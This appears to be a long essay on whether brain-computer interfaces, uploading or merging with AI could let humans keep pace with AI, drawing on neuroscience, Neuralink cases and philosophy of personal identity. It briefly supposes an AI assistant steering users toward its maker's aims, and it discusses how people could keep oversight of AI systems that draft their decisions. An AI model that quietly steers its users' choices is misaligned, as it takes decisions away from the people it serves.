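Brain-computer interfaces could help adults, who are too old for embryo selection. Existing implants let some paralysed people type and move a cursor, and other implants decode the speech that a person is trying to produce. These devices restore abilities lost to injury or illness. To enhance a healthy person, an implant would have to work better than the voice and hands she already has.

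That may be hard, because hands and mouths might not be what slows people down. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about ten bits of information a second. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word, that makes ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, since a reader can often guess the next letter. So:

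2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Zheng and Meister count only differences that affect the task. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing. To check whether slow fingers explain the result, they also look at tasks other than typing. Someone giving a talk at a comfortable 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits a second, which is hardly faster than typing. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube before solving it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who studied one for 5.5 seconds absorbed about 12 bits a second. Someone who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds absorbed about 18 bits a second.

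Ten bits a second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister list estimates from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. Even 50 is tiny next to the 1.6 billion or so bits a second that the colour-detecting cells of one eye can transmit. The brain discards nearly all of this before a person acts.

If this estimate applies to implants, people won't communicate much faster with them than they can now. *Thinking Slowly*, Caltech's article about the study, concludes that a brain would still communicate through a neural interface at ten bits a second. Buterin hopes to cut the gap between a person's responses from seconds to milliseconds, but this would then be only partly achievable, because the person would still need time to decide what to do.

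Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious. All the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the head. Jiang still doubts that adding electrodes would speed people up in proportion. An implant may record a great deal of brain activity, but only some of it can be decoded, and only some of that is anything the person wants to say. For example, if a woman is considering a job offer, an implant might detect excitement, worry and a half-formed "yes" within a fraction of a second, but she would still have to work out whether "yes" was her answer.

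Jiang also mentions evidence that the brain's timing may be hard to change. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the brain's electrical rhythms stayed at similar frequencies, possibly because muscles work in much the same way in all mammals and the brain has to time its commands to suit them. This is speculative, but if it is right, making a brain think a thousand times faster would take much more than a better connection.

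Sending information into the brain with an implant is no easier. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already deliver information very well. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with what the person already believes and can do, and scientists are far from understanding how the brain stores any of this. Jiang argues that a pianist's skill depends on her own hands and hearing, and on years of correcting mistakes, so copying her brain activity into someone with different hands wouldn't make him a pianist. Stimulation might still help him learn faster.

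Bits per second are a poor measure of influence, though. A president who decides whether to go to war may give a one-bit answer, yet she has a lot of influence. Ten bits per second could be enough for someone who faced a few important questions and understood them. It would be far too little for someone who had to check thousands of AI decisions every second, and a faster implant would not speed up their judgement.

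### From a wiring map to a working brain

Uploads could escape these limits, since software can run faster on faster hardware. But uploading is much further from working than the other two technologies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on uploading.

They distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the right outputs by any method, whereas an emulation produces them by the same internal causes as the original brain, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation would retrieve her actual memory or report that she had none.

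A wiring map, or connectome, is neither of these. It shows which neurons connect to which, much as a street map shows which roads meet. Nobody could work out from a street map alone how heavy the traffic is on a Monday morning. The difference is clear from the state of research in September 2025:

| Animal | Wiring map | Working models |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete for several worms | Crawl and respond to simple cues |
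| Fruit fly | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain scanned, with tracing and checking under way | Predict activity in an eye-movement circuit and imitate a response to moving scenery |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, mostly unchecked | Imitate pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
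| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Run at nearly the scale of a human brain, with greatly simplified biology |

The simulations in the human entry test whether computers can handle so many neurons, and they don't reproduce any particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of all these animals on ten measures, and none did well on all ten.

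A map of the roundworm's wiring has not been enough to simulate the animal fully. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published the first map of their connections in 1986. One project has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011. Its virtual worm can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find its way by smell as a real worm can. Part of the trouble is that neurons also send chemical signals that don't follow the wiring. When researchers activated the neurons in worms' heads and watched the others respond, the signals often took routes that researchers would not have predicted from the map.

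Doing this for humans would be much harder. Researchers can take as long as they need to scan a dead brain slice by slice, but they can record its activity only while the animal is alive. They have not yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch each signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recording to remain extremely difficult in mammals. Anyone uploading a person would therefore have to infer the neurons' behavior from their structure, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

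Cost is another obstacle. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so mapping all of them at $100 each would cost more than $8 trillion. The price may continue to fall, but human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young fish's. Computing power is less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single modern AI chip would be fast enough to run a simplified model of a mouse brain, but would not have enough memory to hold it.

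### Whether people could gain time

Nobody has shown that enhancement, uploading or merging with AI could let people keep up with AI if its development continues unrestricted. People who hope to keep up usually expect AI to speed up research on these technologies, or governments to slow AI down.

AI has already helped make brain mapping cheaper by tracing neurons through millions of images, which used to take people years. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 LessWrong post, predicts that advanced AI could develop uploading quickly, and that uploads could then run faster, copy themselves and improve gradually until they were superintelligent. If so, people might catch up with AI even after falling far behind.

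People would need advanced AI to develop the enhancements or uploading first. If AI already controlled the laboratories, it could decide whether to help them. Keeping pace with AI in this way therefore depends on a period when AI is good enough to solve neuroscience but humans can still tell it what to do. Even then, enhanced children would take years to grow up, and doctors would want to know how an implant affected people after several years.

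Brain research meant to help humans catch up with AI could also speed up AI and leave humans further behind. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to decode how the brain stores thoughts, AI researchers might use the half-finished work before anyone could help a patient with it. The LessWrong commenter warns that understanding parts of the brain better could lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone emulated a particular person.

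Slowing AI would avoid some of these problems. *We have to Upgrade* estimates that people will need about 15 years to enhance themselves and will lose control of AI in about six. The post acknowledges that both figures are guesses, but they imply that humanity would need about nine more years. Another commenter, who studied neuroscience before moving to AI safety, thinks enhancement would require delaying AI by about 20 years, and that effort would do more to lengthen the delay than to shorten the research. A third commenter thinks that even if researchers already had prototypes that worked on chimpanzees, adapting them for humans and testing them would probably take 15 years.

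A 20-year delay would give children chosen as embryos today time to grow up, but they would still be no match for superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless want humanity to augment people, because they think smarter humans might find a way out of the danger. They say this work is no substitute for stopping AI research. Under their plan, others would hold back AI while augmented people looked for a solution, so augmented people would not have to outpace it.

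If every child gained 7.3 IQ points, most people's abilities would hardly change, but scores above 145 would become more than three times as common. A few thousand extra people with exceptional ability could make a large difference to a difficult field. The commenter who expects uploads to come from AI thinks enhancement would keep people competitive for only a few weeks or months, so its main value would be in improving early decisions, such as how to make the first advanced AI systems safe.

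People might also have an advantage for a while without any new implant. Another reply to the post describes the idea of "cyborg periods". In each kind of work, humans are at first better than AI, then a human with an AI system is better than AI alone, and eventually AI does better without the human. For example, a doctor might at first catch tumours that a program misses, then do best by checking the program's results, and eventually be wrong most of the time when overruling it.

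The periods when merged people could add something that AI lacked would start and end at different times in different kinds of work. AI might write software without human help while still needing help to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty. Merged people would have real influence during such a period because others would need what they added. But they could lose that influence in one kind of work after another, and enhancement might only postpone the loss if AI improved faster than they did.

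A temporary advantage could still have lasting effects. People who had one for five years could use it to decide who may own powerful AI systems, who can shut them down and which decisions AI may never make alone. They would have to make those rules hard to undo, because AI systems might be much better at finding ways around them by the time the advantage ended.

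## Whether a person joined to an AI system still decides

Merged people could use a temporary advantage to make lasting rules, but this would preserve human influence only if the people, and not their AI systems, chose the rules. Buterin and Sutskever both hope that a close enough connection would make an AI system's work the person's own. Philosophers debated whether a tool can become part of someone's mind long before either of them proposed this.

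### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a mind can include things outside the body. They start with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can imagine the rotation, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate the shape on the screen, which takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which saves them some thinking.

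Clark and Chalmers imagine a player with an implant that turns the shape as fast as the button does. They say the implant's work would be part of her thinking, just as imagining the shape would be. The button does the same job, and they see no reason to treat it differently only because it is outside her skull. In their view, if people would call a process thinking inside the head, they should also call it thinking outside.

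Clark and Chalmers extend this argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone to the wrong street, although nothing inside his body would have been different.

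A surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and she might forget the address after a few drinks, so the obvious objection that somebody could steal Otto's notebook has a parallel in her case. Otto looks things up more slowly than Inga remembers them, but a person with slow recall still has beliefs. If these replies work, an AI system wouldn't have to be inside someone's head to be part of her mind, so a phone could qualify and an implant might not.

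Clark and Chalmers don't think every useful object qualifies. They list four features of Otto's notebook that make the case clear:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers considered the last condition, past conscious acceptance, debatable because people may acquire some beliefs without it. They thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions unless someone was unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. A person who consults an AI model before every decision comes much closer to meeting them.

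### An assistant with aims of its own

Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI system can have aims of its own, at least in the sense of pushing results towards something other than what its user wants. This doesn't require feelings or a secret plan. For instance, if a company trains an assistant to keep people subscribed, the assistant may tend to give whatever advice keeps them paying.

Automatic acceptance is fairly safe for Otto because he wrote the notebook himself, but an assistant produces sentences its user has never seen. Accepting them more readily strengthens the case for calling the assistant part of her mind, but also makes her less likely to notice if its advice serves someone else. The minister who has signed every AI draft unchanged for six years easily meets the first three conditions. She fails only the fourth, because she had not accepted the contents before the system wrote them.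 If that condition is optional, the drafts could count as her own thinking, and she might have been governing the whole time.

Making the fourth condition compulsory would be too strict. People use AI systems partly to get ideas they haven't had, so they can't have accepted every idea beforehand. Requiring them to have accepted the aim would be more sensible. A woman who asks for the cheapest reliable way to heat her house has chosen the standard for judging the answer, even if the assistant recommends a heat pump and she has never heard of one.

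Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had written in his notebook, but they don't think every such puzzle has a definite answer. A theory of belief can perhaps leave this one open. Whether the entry counts as Otto's belief matters less for questions of power, because either way the person who wrote it has decided where he goes.

Clark and Chalmers also allow that one person's mind could include parts of other people's minds. Someone might rely on a secretary or an accountant as Otto relies on his notebook, and a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. But the waiter could remember her tastes perfectly and still recommend the fish because the kitchen has too much of it. Even if his memory is part of her mind, the recommendation isn't her decision.

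People don't direct every part of their own brains. A man with a tic doesn't decide to blink, though the blink starts in his brain. So even if an AI system is part of someone's mind, that person may not direct it.

Clark and Chalmers also suggest that the notebook is part of Otto himself, not just part of his memory. If an AI system is likewise part of the woman who merges with it, then she does whatever it does and can never lose control to it. A definition of humanity that includes every AI system has the same problem, because it counts an AI takeover as humanity staying in power. Finding out who decides requires comparing what the living person wants with what the system does, even if both belong to one mind.

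### When an AI copilot finishes the movement

Brain-computer interfaces make this comparison easier, because engineers can record the person's signal separately from the machine's contribution. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes "shared control", in which a device combines signals from the user's brain with information from sensors. Engineers have mainly used it to make emergency stops, avoid obstacles and partly automate steering. The review describes a trade-off between the user's autonomy and the actions the sensors prompt. But a wheelchair that brakes before it hits a wall is probably doing what its user wants, even if her brain signal at that moment means "forward".

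In 2025, Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested an AI copilot for people using a brain-computer interface (UCLA Samueli Newsroom, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). The four participants, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down, wore caps that recorded electrical activity through the scalp, which required no surgery. A decoder translated the signals into movements, while the AI system inferred what the participant was trying to do and helped them do it.

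In one task, the participants moved a cursor to eight targets on a screen and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. All four participants were significantly faster with the AI system. The paralysed participant finished the block task in about six and a half minutes with it and couldn't finish without it. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, which reproduces the journal publisher's press release, reports that his cursor control was 3.9 times better with the AI system, and the other participants' control 2.1 times better.

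These are large improvements, though four people are too few to show how well the system would work for others. The copilot let the paralysed man do more through the interface, so in Bales's terms it gave him more power-to.

It is harder to tell how much the participant decided. The researchers set the goals, so the experiment tested how well participants could carry out instructions. Choosing one of eight targets takes three yes-or-no answers. If a participant supplied those answers and the AI system supplied nearly all the movement, he still chose where the cursor went. But if the AI system could predict the next target without him, the score might be just as good even if his brain signals made little difference. To distinguish these cases, researchers could have participants choose their own targets, write them down where the AI system couldn't see them, and sometimes change their minds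 halfway.

Users seem to care how much of an action they control themselves. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems that wait for a particular brain signal and then carry out a whole action automatically. These systems can perform better than a person controlling the device directly, but users in earlier research preferred more control.

People can feel in control when they aren't. If a cursor always lands where a woman meant it to, she may feel that she is moving it, even if an AI system is predicting her choices from her habits. She might discover this only when she wants something unusual. Another user might feel helpless because a poor decoder keeps misreading her, even though no AI system is steering. People's reports of their sense of control are therefore better evidence of how an interface feels than of who decides.

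How well a human-AI team performs also doesn't show whether the person is deciding. A doctor who is usually wrong when she overrules a diagnostic program makes the pair less accurate, but she is still making the decisions. If she stopped overruling it, the results would improve, but she would have less influence over them. Studies of what people add to human-AI teams therefore need to measure whether people change the results as well as whether they improve them.

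### Replies drafted by a chatbot

Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* describes a 2025 case in which the AI system contributed words. Bradford Smith has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away muscle control, and he can't speak. He was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, which lets him move a cursor by thinking. He invited questions on the social network X and used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to write some of his answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

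Smith had previously typed with a slow eye-tracking device, according to t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*. Grok made him faster by suggesting replies and writing drafts. Eran Klein, a neurologist who studies the ethics of brain implants, told reporters there was a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Smith's claim to be responsible is reasonable. A president is responsible for a speech that somebody else wrote if she could have read and changed it. But most people can rephrase a sentence in seconds. Someone who types with an implant may have to work much harder to replace a draft than to accept it, so Smith might approve a sentence that was only roughly what he meant.

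Smith also described a friend who wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses. He picked one of the AI system's suggestions, a bouquet of carrots. He thought it was funny and creative, and nothing forced him to choose it, but the AI system had determined which ideas he saw. This hardly matters for a present, but it would matter a great deal if a finance minister could choose only among three budgets from an AI system, and all three closed the same hospitals.

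Tangermann asks whether Musk, who controls Neuralink, xAI and X, could be influencing Smith's answers. The article gives no evidence that he was, but he had power over the implant, the chatbot and the website where the answers appeared. A single case also can't show how much Grok changed what Smith would otherwise have said.

By November 2026, Neuralink was testing a system that could operate a computer as well as write text. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial in the home of a man with ALS who can't move or speak unaided. He can silently say "Hey, Neuralink" and think of a task, and Grok then takes control of his computer to do it. The system also detects when he is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button to start and stop it.

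This could be a great help to someone who is losing the ability to press buttons. But pressing the button also showed that he meant to send the words and wasn't just thinking them. Without it, the system has to infer which words he means to send. In the same company's speech trial, one participant typed 75 words a minute in the first week with an error rate of 5.8%. If that rate counts wrong words, there were about four every minute. A wrong word is usually harmless in a message to a friend, but in an instruction to an AI agent it could send money to the wrong person.

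Neuralink's engineers have made it quicker to correct dictation errors, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). But they tested the new functions with only one participant, and the company has not published detailed figures on how accurately the system recognises commands or how reliably it works with Grok. It is too early to say how often Grok does what the user intended.

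### An invented example of shared control

An invented example shows why it is hard to put a number on a person's share of a decision. Suppose a woman with an implant decides how much to save each month together with an AI system. Her brain signal accurately reports how much more or less than usual she wants to save, and the AI system produces a figure of its own. A program then combines them:

change in savings = 0.2 × her figure + 0.8 × the AI's figure

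If she wants to save £100 more than usual and the AI system's figure is £50 less than usual, she ends up saving £20 less than usual. She has some effect on the amount, but she still saves less when she wanted to save more.

Now suppose that the two figures vary equally from month to month and have nothing to do with each other. Statisticians measure this variation by variance, which depends on the square of each weight. The share of the variation in her savings that her signal explains is

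0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.04 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 6%

The program gives her figure a weight of 20%, but someone who knew only what she wanted could predict very little about how much she would save.

The result changes if the AI system's figure is usually close to hers. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.9, where 1 would mean that they always moved exactly in step. Her aim then explains

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9)² ÷ (0.2² + 0.8² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.8464 ÷ 0.968 ≈ 87%

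The program still gives her only 20% of the weight, but her savings now closely match what she wants. In this way, a good copilot could do most of the work while leaving the person in charge.

The 87% doesn't show that she is in charge, though, because her aim would explain that much of the variation whether the AI system adapted to her or she adapted to it. Perhaps the system learned what she wanted and adjusted its figure. Or perhaps it spent months telling her how much a sensible person would save, and she came to agree.

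The two cases come apart when something changes. Suppose her sister falls ill, and she decides for reasons of her own to save £100 more. If the AI system follows her, its figure will rise by about £90 and her savings by £92. If it had been shaping her aims instead, its figure won't change and her savings will rise by only £20. The company that runs the AI system could also raise its figure by £100:

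| Change | Effect on savings if the AI follows her | Effect on savings if she follows the AI |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to save £100 more for her own reasons | £92 more | £20 more |
| The company raises the AI's figure by £100 | £80 more | £98 more |

In the second row, the company's change also persuades her to want to save £90 more, so her savings rise by £98 if she follows the AI. In a survey, she would say she was happy with the result. Even if the AI normally follows her, the company can move her savings almost as much as she can.

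A third possibility is that neither follows the other, and she and the AI system both respond to the same news about interest rates. Their figures would match as long as only the news mattered, but if her sister fell ill, her savings would again rise by only £20.

### Testing who decides

The example suggests testing control by changing what the person wants and seeing whether the action changes too. The change must come from something other than the AI system. Researchers could give volunteers new goals in an experiment, as they could with the cursor. In ordinary life, they could observe people after a bereavement, a new job or a month without the AI system. If a woman's aims change and her AI system carries on as before, she has less control than the earlier match between her aims and its actions suggested.

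A good assistant shouldn't follow every passing wish. A man with a gambling problem might ask his AI system to block his bank card whenever he tries to place a bet. When the system refuses him late at night, it is following an aim he chose earlier and still endorses in the morning. The test should use aims that people still hold after they have had time to think. He should also be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps after waiting a week. Otherwise, his earlier self and the AI system could control him permanently.

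This allows for people changing their minds, unlike the mathematical model of AI advice described earlier. But someone has to find out what caused the change. A woman might become a vegetarian because she visited a farm or because her assistant kept steering her away from meat.

People also need to be able to notice what the system is doing, refuse it and undo it. An AI system might follow a woman's aims for years and then start to misread them. If it acts a thousand times a second, she can't check each action, but she might be able to check a daily summary, as long as the same system doesn't write it unsupervised. She can easily reverse some actions, such as moving money between her own accounts, but she needs to be able to stop actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a secret, before they happen.

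A person can freely refuse an AI system's advice only if refusing wouldn't leave her much worse off. An employee who would lose her job for rejecting her AI assistant's advice is not free to refuse it, even if the software has a button marked "no". Someone who depends on the system to speak is in a similar position. If Smith's only alternative to Grok's draft were to say nothing for ten minutes, his accepting a draft would not always show that he freely agreed with it.

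Whether the person still decides also depends on who can change the AI system. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, describe science fiction in which governments or companies hack people's thoughts and cut off their implants. They also imagine employers or governments requiring people to have chips. A company could change the result without hacking anyone's thoughts by adjusting the AI system's output, as in the savings example. It could also threaten to turn the system off, and a woman who could no longer work without it might comply.

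Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If so, secretly altering an assistant that someone relied on for her thinking might be comparable to operating on her brain without consent, which is a good reason to restrict such changes. She would have more control if the law required her permission for each change, and more still if she could return to an older version. But permission protects her only if somebody she trusts can explain what the change will do.

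These tests can give different results for different decisions. A man might direct every sentence his AI assistant writes for him but have no idea how it invests his pension. A person can also meet a test only partly, so there may be no exact point at which they stop deciding.

### When approval becomes automatic

A hypothetical hospital director has an AI assistant that plans staffing. She used to object to its plans and rewrite parts of them. For the past 300 weeks, she has approved every plan unchanged.

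Her record alone doesn't show whether she is still in charge. The assistant might have learned exactly what she wants, so she has no reason to object. Or she might have stopped reading, or might have adopted the assistant's priorities after seeing them every Monday for nearly six years.

Suppose her father has a bad fall one night on a ward with too few nurses, and she decides that night staffing should come first. If she tells the assistant and the next plans move nurses to the night shift, her aims still affect what happens. But if the plans stay the same and she keeps signing them, her approval makes little difference.

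The hospital could also test her directly. With her agreement, it could occasionally give her a false plan that conflicted with something she cared about, such as closing a children's ward she had promised to protect. Another member of staff would make sure nobody carried it out. She might sign one false plan because she was tired, but if she signed eighteen out of twenty, her signature would offer almost no protection against a bad plan from the assistant.

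She may have the legal right to refuse a plan but be unable to use it. If nobody at the hospital remembers how to plan staffing without the assistant, rejecting Monday's plan could leave the wards without nurses. She could correct a bad rota the following week, but reopening a ward after its staff had found other jobs might take years. If the assistant's maker released an update that favoured cheaper temporary staff, and she signed the new plans without noticing, the maker would have more influence over the hospital's staffing than she did.

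She could object that people in charge have always delegated. Presidents sign documents they haven't read, and company owners leave daily decisions to managers. An owner who delegates can still keep a good deal of power if she can tell when the manager is doing badly and can replace him. Her information may come from customers, accountants and other employees, who often disagree with one another. If the hospital's assistant writes both the plans and the reports on how well they worked, the director has no such check. Sutskever's passive owners are in the same position.

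Delegating to an AI system also affects humanity's power in a way that delegating to people doesn't. When a president lets her staff run the country, she may lose influence, but other humans gain it. If AI assistants make the decisions and everyone who approves them does so without reading them, there may be no humans whose wishes affect the result.

The director could recover some influence without giving up the assistant. Once a month, she could write down her priorities and a rough plan before seeing the assistant's. This would keep her in practice and record what she wanted before it made a suggestion. She could then ask another person, or an AI system from a different company, to explain the main differences between the plans. She might still choose the assistant's plan most of the time. If she had slowly adopted the assistant's priorities as her own, though, the monthly exercise would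 not reveal it. She would need to compare her current priorities with what she had written years earlier and ask what had changed her mind.

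## Whether an uploaded person is the same person

The hospital director can compare her priorities with her old notes because she is still alive to read them. Someone who uploads may not survive to make that comparison. A finance minister might upload on a Friday, in a procedure that destroys her brain, and on Monday an upload with all her memories might sign the budget. If the upload is the minister, she has kept her job, but if she died on Friday, the job has gone to a successor who remembers being appointed but whom nobody appointed.

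A whole population that uploaded would keep its influence if the uploads were the same people, and would otherwise hand all of it to successors. Power already passes to successors as people die, but people generally know that their children will outlive them. If the uploads were different people, those who uploaded because they expected to survive would have given up their influence by mistake, and nobody would be left to point this out.

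### What it takes to survive

An upload could be exactly like the minister without being her. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would think and feel as he does, but if somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him. The minister survives as the upload only if something more than resemblance connects them, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

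On the biological account, a person survives only as long as her living brain or body does. An upload has neither, so uploading kills her however accurate the copy is.

On the psychological account, a person survives if the later memories, intentions and character come from the earlier ones in the right way. The minister could then survive as software, much as a novel survives a new printing. People who hold this view usually add that the upload must be conscious.

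According to another account, a person survives only if her stream of consciousness is unbroken. This fits the feeling that a person is whoever is having her experiences, but experience seems to stop in deep anaesthesia. *Structural brain preservation* describes operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity temporarily stops. The patients' long-term memories and personalities survive largely intact. If a break in the stream ended the person, someone else would wake up after each of these operations. Defenders can reply that the same brain restarts the same stream, but then the person's survival seems to depend on the brain.

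The three accounts give different answers for different methods of uploading:

| Account | Gradual replacement while awake | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the brain alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same living body | The person dies at some point | The person dies | The person survives in her body only |
| Same psychology | The person survives | The person survives | Both have a claim to be her |
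| Same stream of consciousness | The person survives if the stream continues | The person probably dies | The person survives in her body only |

Turner and Schneider also mention two older views. One holds that a person is a soul, so she survives only if her soul goes with the upload, and it is hard to see how an engineer could check whether it had. The other holds that the self is an illusion, so there was never a self that could survive.

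### Replacing the brain a little at a time

In his main argument that people could survive uploading, Chalmers imagines a man called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old part did. After 100 months, no living brain is left.

Dave is surely still Dave after the first month. Each later operation changes no more than the first, so it shouldn't end his life either. If the man after each operation is the same person as the man before it, then the man after the last operation is Dave, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*.

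Small steps can add up to a large change, so a critic could say that survival comes in degrees and that the operations kill Dave slowly. Chalmers replies that the brain replaces its own matter over the years, so by the same reasoning ordinary life might be slowly killing everyone. A defender of the biological account can respond that a living brain keeps itself alive by taking in new molecules, whereas Dave's surgeons are removing living tissue.

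Chalmers then considers faster replacement. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over a few hours or a few seconds. Replacing the whole brain at once would be the limit of this series, so perhaps he could survive that too.

The last step is the weakest. A ship restored plank by plank is still the same ship, but a perfect duplicate built in another harbour is arguably a new one. The half-restored ships in between may make the difference. Chalmers considers this the best reply for people who think instant uploading is fatal. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to make a copy.

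### When there are two candidates

Now suppose that a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts an upload. Dave walks out of the clinic, goes home and sleeps in his own bed. Most people would say that he is Dave and the upload is a copy. Chalmers sets out the argument that follows:

1. If Dave's brain survives the scan, the upload is not Dave.
2. If the upload is not Dave when his brain survives, it is not Dave when the scan destroys his brain.
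3. So when the scan destroys his brain, the upload is not Dave.

The problem remains even without Dave's body, which makes the first premise look obvious. Suppose that the scan destroys his brain and the clinic starts two uploads, one in Nairobi and one in Quebec. If both were Dave, they would be the same person. But somebody could delete the Quebec upload while the Nairobi one carried on, so they must be two people. Neither upload has a better claim to be Dave than the other.

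A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics makes this argument and compares uploading to twinning. About one in 200 early embryos splits in two, and neither twin can be identical to the embryo they both came from. The post answers "Yes, and also no" to the question of whether the embryo survives.

One could resist the argument by saying that a person survives as whichever later being continues her most closely. Dave would survive as his body if it were still alive, and otherwise as the upload. This rejects the second premise, but it makes survival depend on events that seem irrelevant. The minister's upload would be the minister if the technicians had destroyed her brain on Friday, but an impostor if they had forgotten to, so the upload's right to sign the budget would depend on whether the brain was still in the clinic's freezer.

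The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a more radical answer. According to Chalmers, Parfit considers a case in which surgeons put the two halves of one brain into different bodies and both halves keep working. Parfit accepts that the original person is not identical to either resulting person. But he thinks she has a special relation to both, "relation R", and that this relation is what matters in survival. If so, losing her identity merely because she has two successors would be nothing like dying. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply to the branching argument.

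Parfit's answer would comfort someone afraid of the procedure. It also makes some sense of the claim that her influence has continued, since both uploads would act on her plans for her reasons. But it doesn't settle who gets her job, because there can be only one finance minister even if both uploads have what matters in survival. The dispute over how copies should vote recurs for every office, bank account and marriage. If the relation can weaken as the uploads change, her influence could also fade over centuries without passing to anyone else at a particular moment.

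### Schneider's warning about gradual merging

People who find instant uploading alarming may prefer to merge with AI slowly, but the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that this could also kill them. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, she begins with patternism, the view that a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is sympathetic to this view, compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which lasts even though the water is always changing.

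Schneider tests patternism with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He signs papers that give the android his legal identity and possessions, then lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up cured. He gets up with the same body and tumour, and the company sends him to the moon for the rest of his life. The android has exactly Jake's pattern, so patternism implies that it is Jake, but the man on the moon is Jake too.

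Schneider concludes that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The man on the moon did, while the android's path began in a laboratory. She says this requirement rules out uploading of any kind. It's less clear that it rules out Dave's operations, because if surgeons put each circuit where the old tissue was, Dave never jumps from one place to another.

Schneider therefore needs a different argument against gradual merging, which she gives in an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* She imagines a product called Merge that moves all of a customer's mental functions to remote computers over five years. If the self depends on a working brain, a customer who replaces too much of hers will kill herself. Schneider calls this "brain drain". She doesn't claim to know that it would happen, and says that if she were dying of a brain tumour she might try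 some chips and hope.

Merging with AI could also end the person if the psychological account is right. Turner and Schneider point out that an enhancement could break the continuity this account requires if it changed someone's memories or personality radically enough. Chalmers is more optimistic here too. He thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of her mind if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before.

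Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter. A perfect upload would remember the minister's childhood and insist that it was her, whether or not she had survived. Chalmers predicts that people will come to accept gradual uploading once their friends and relatives have been through it and say that nothing has changed. He is probably right, but the friends would say so whether or not they had survived. Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements tell customers about the dispute, as drug companies must disclose medical risks. They suggest something like genetic counselling, in which patients discuss a test before they take it.

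### What philosophers, neuroscientists and the public think

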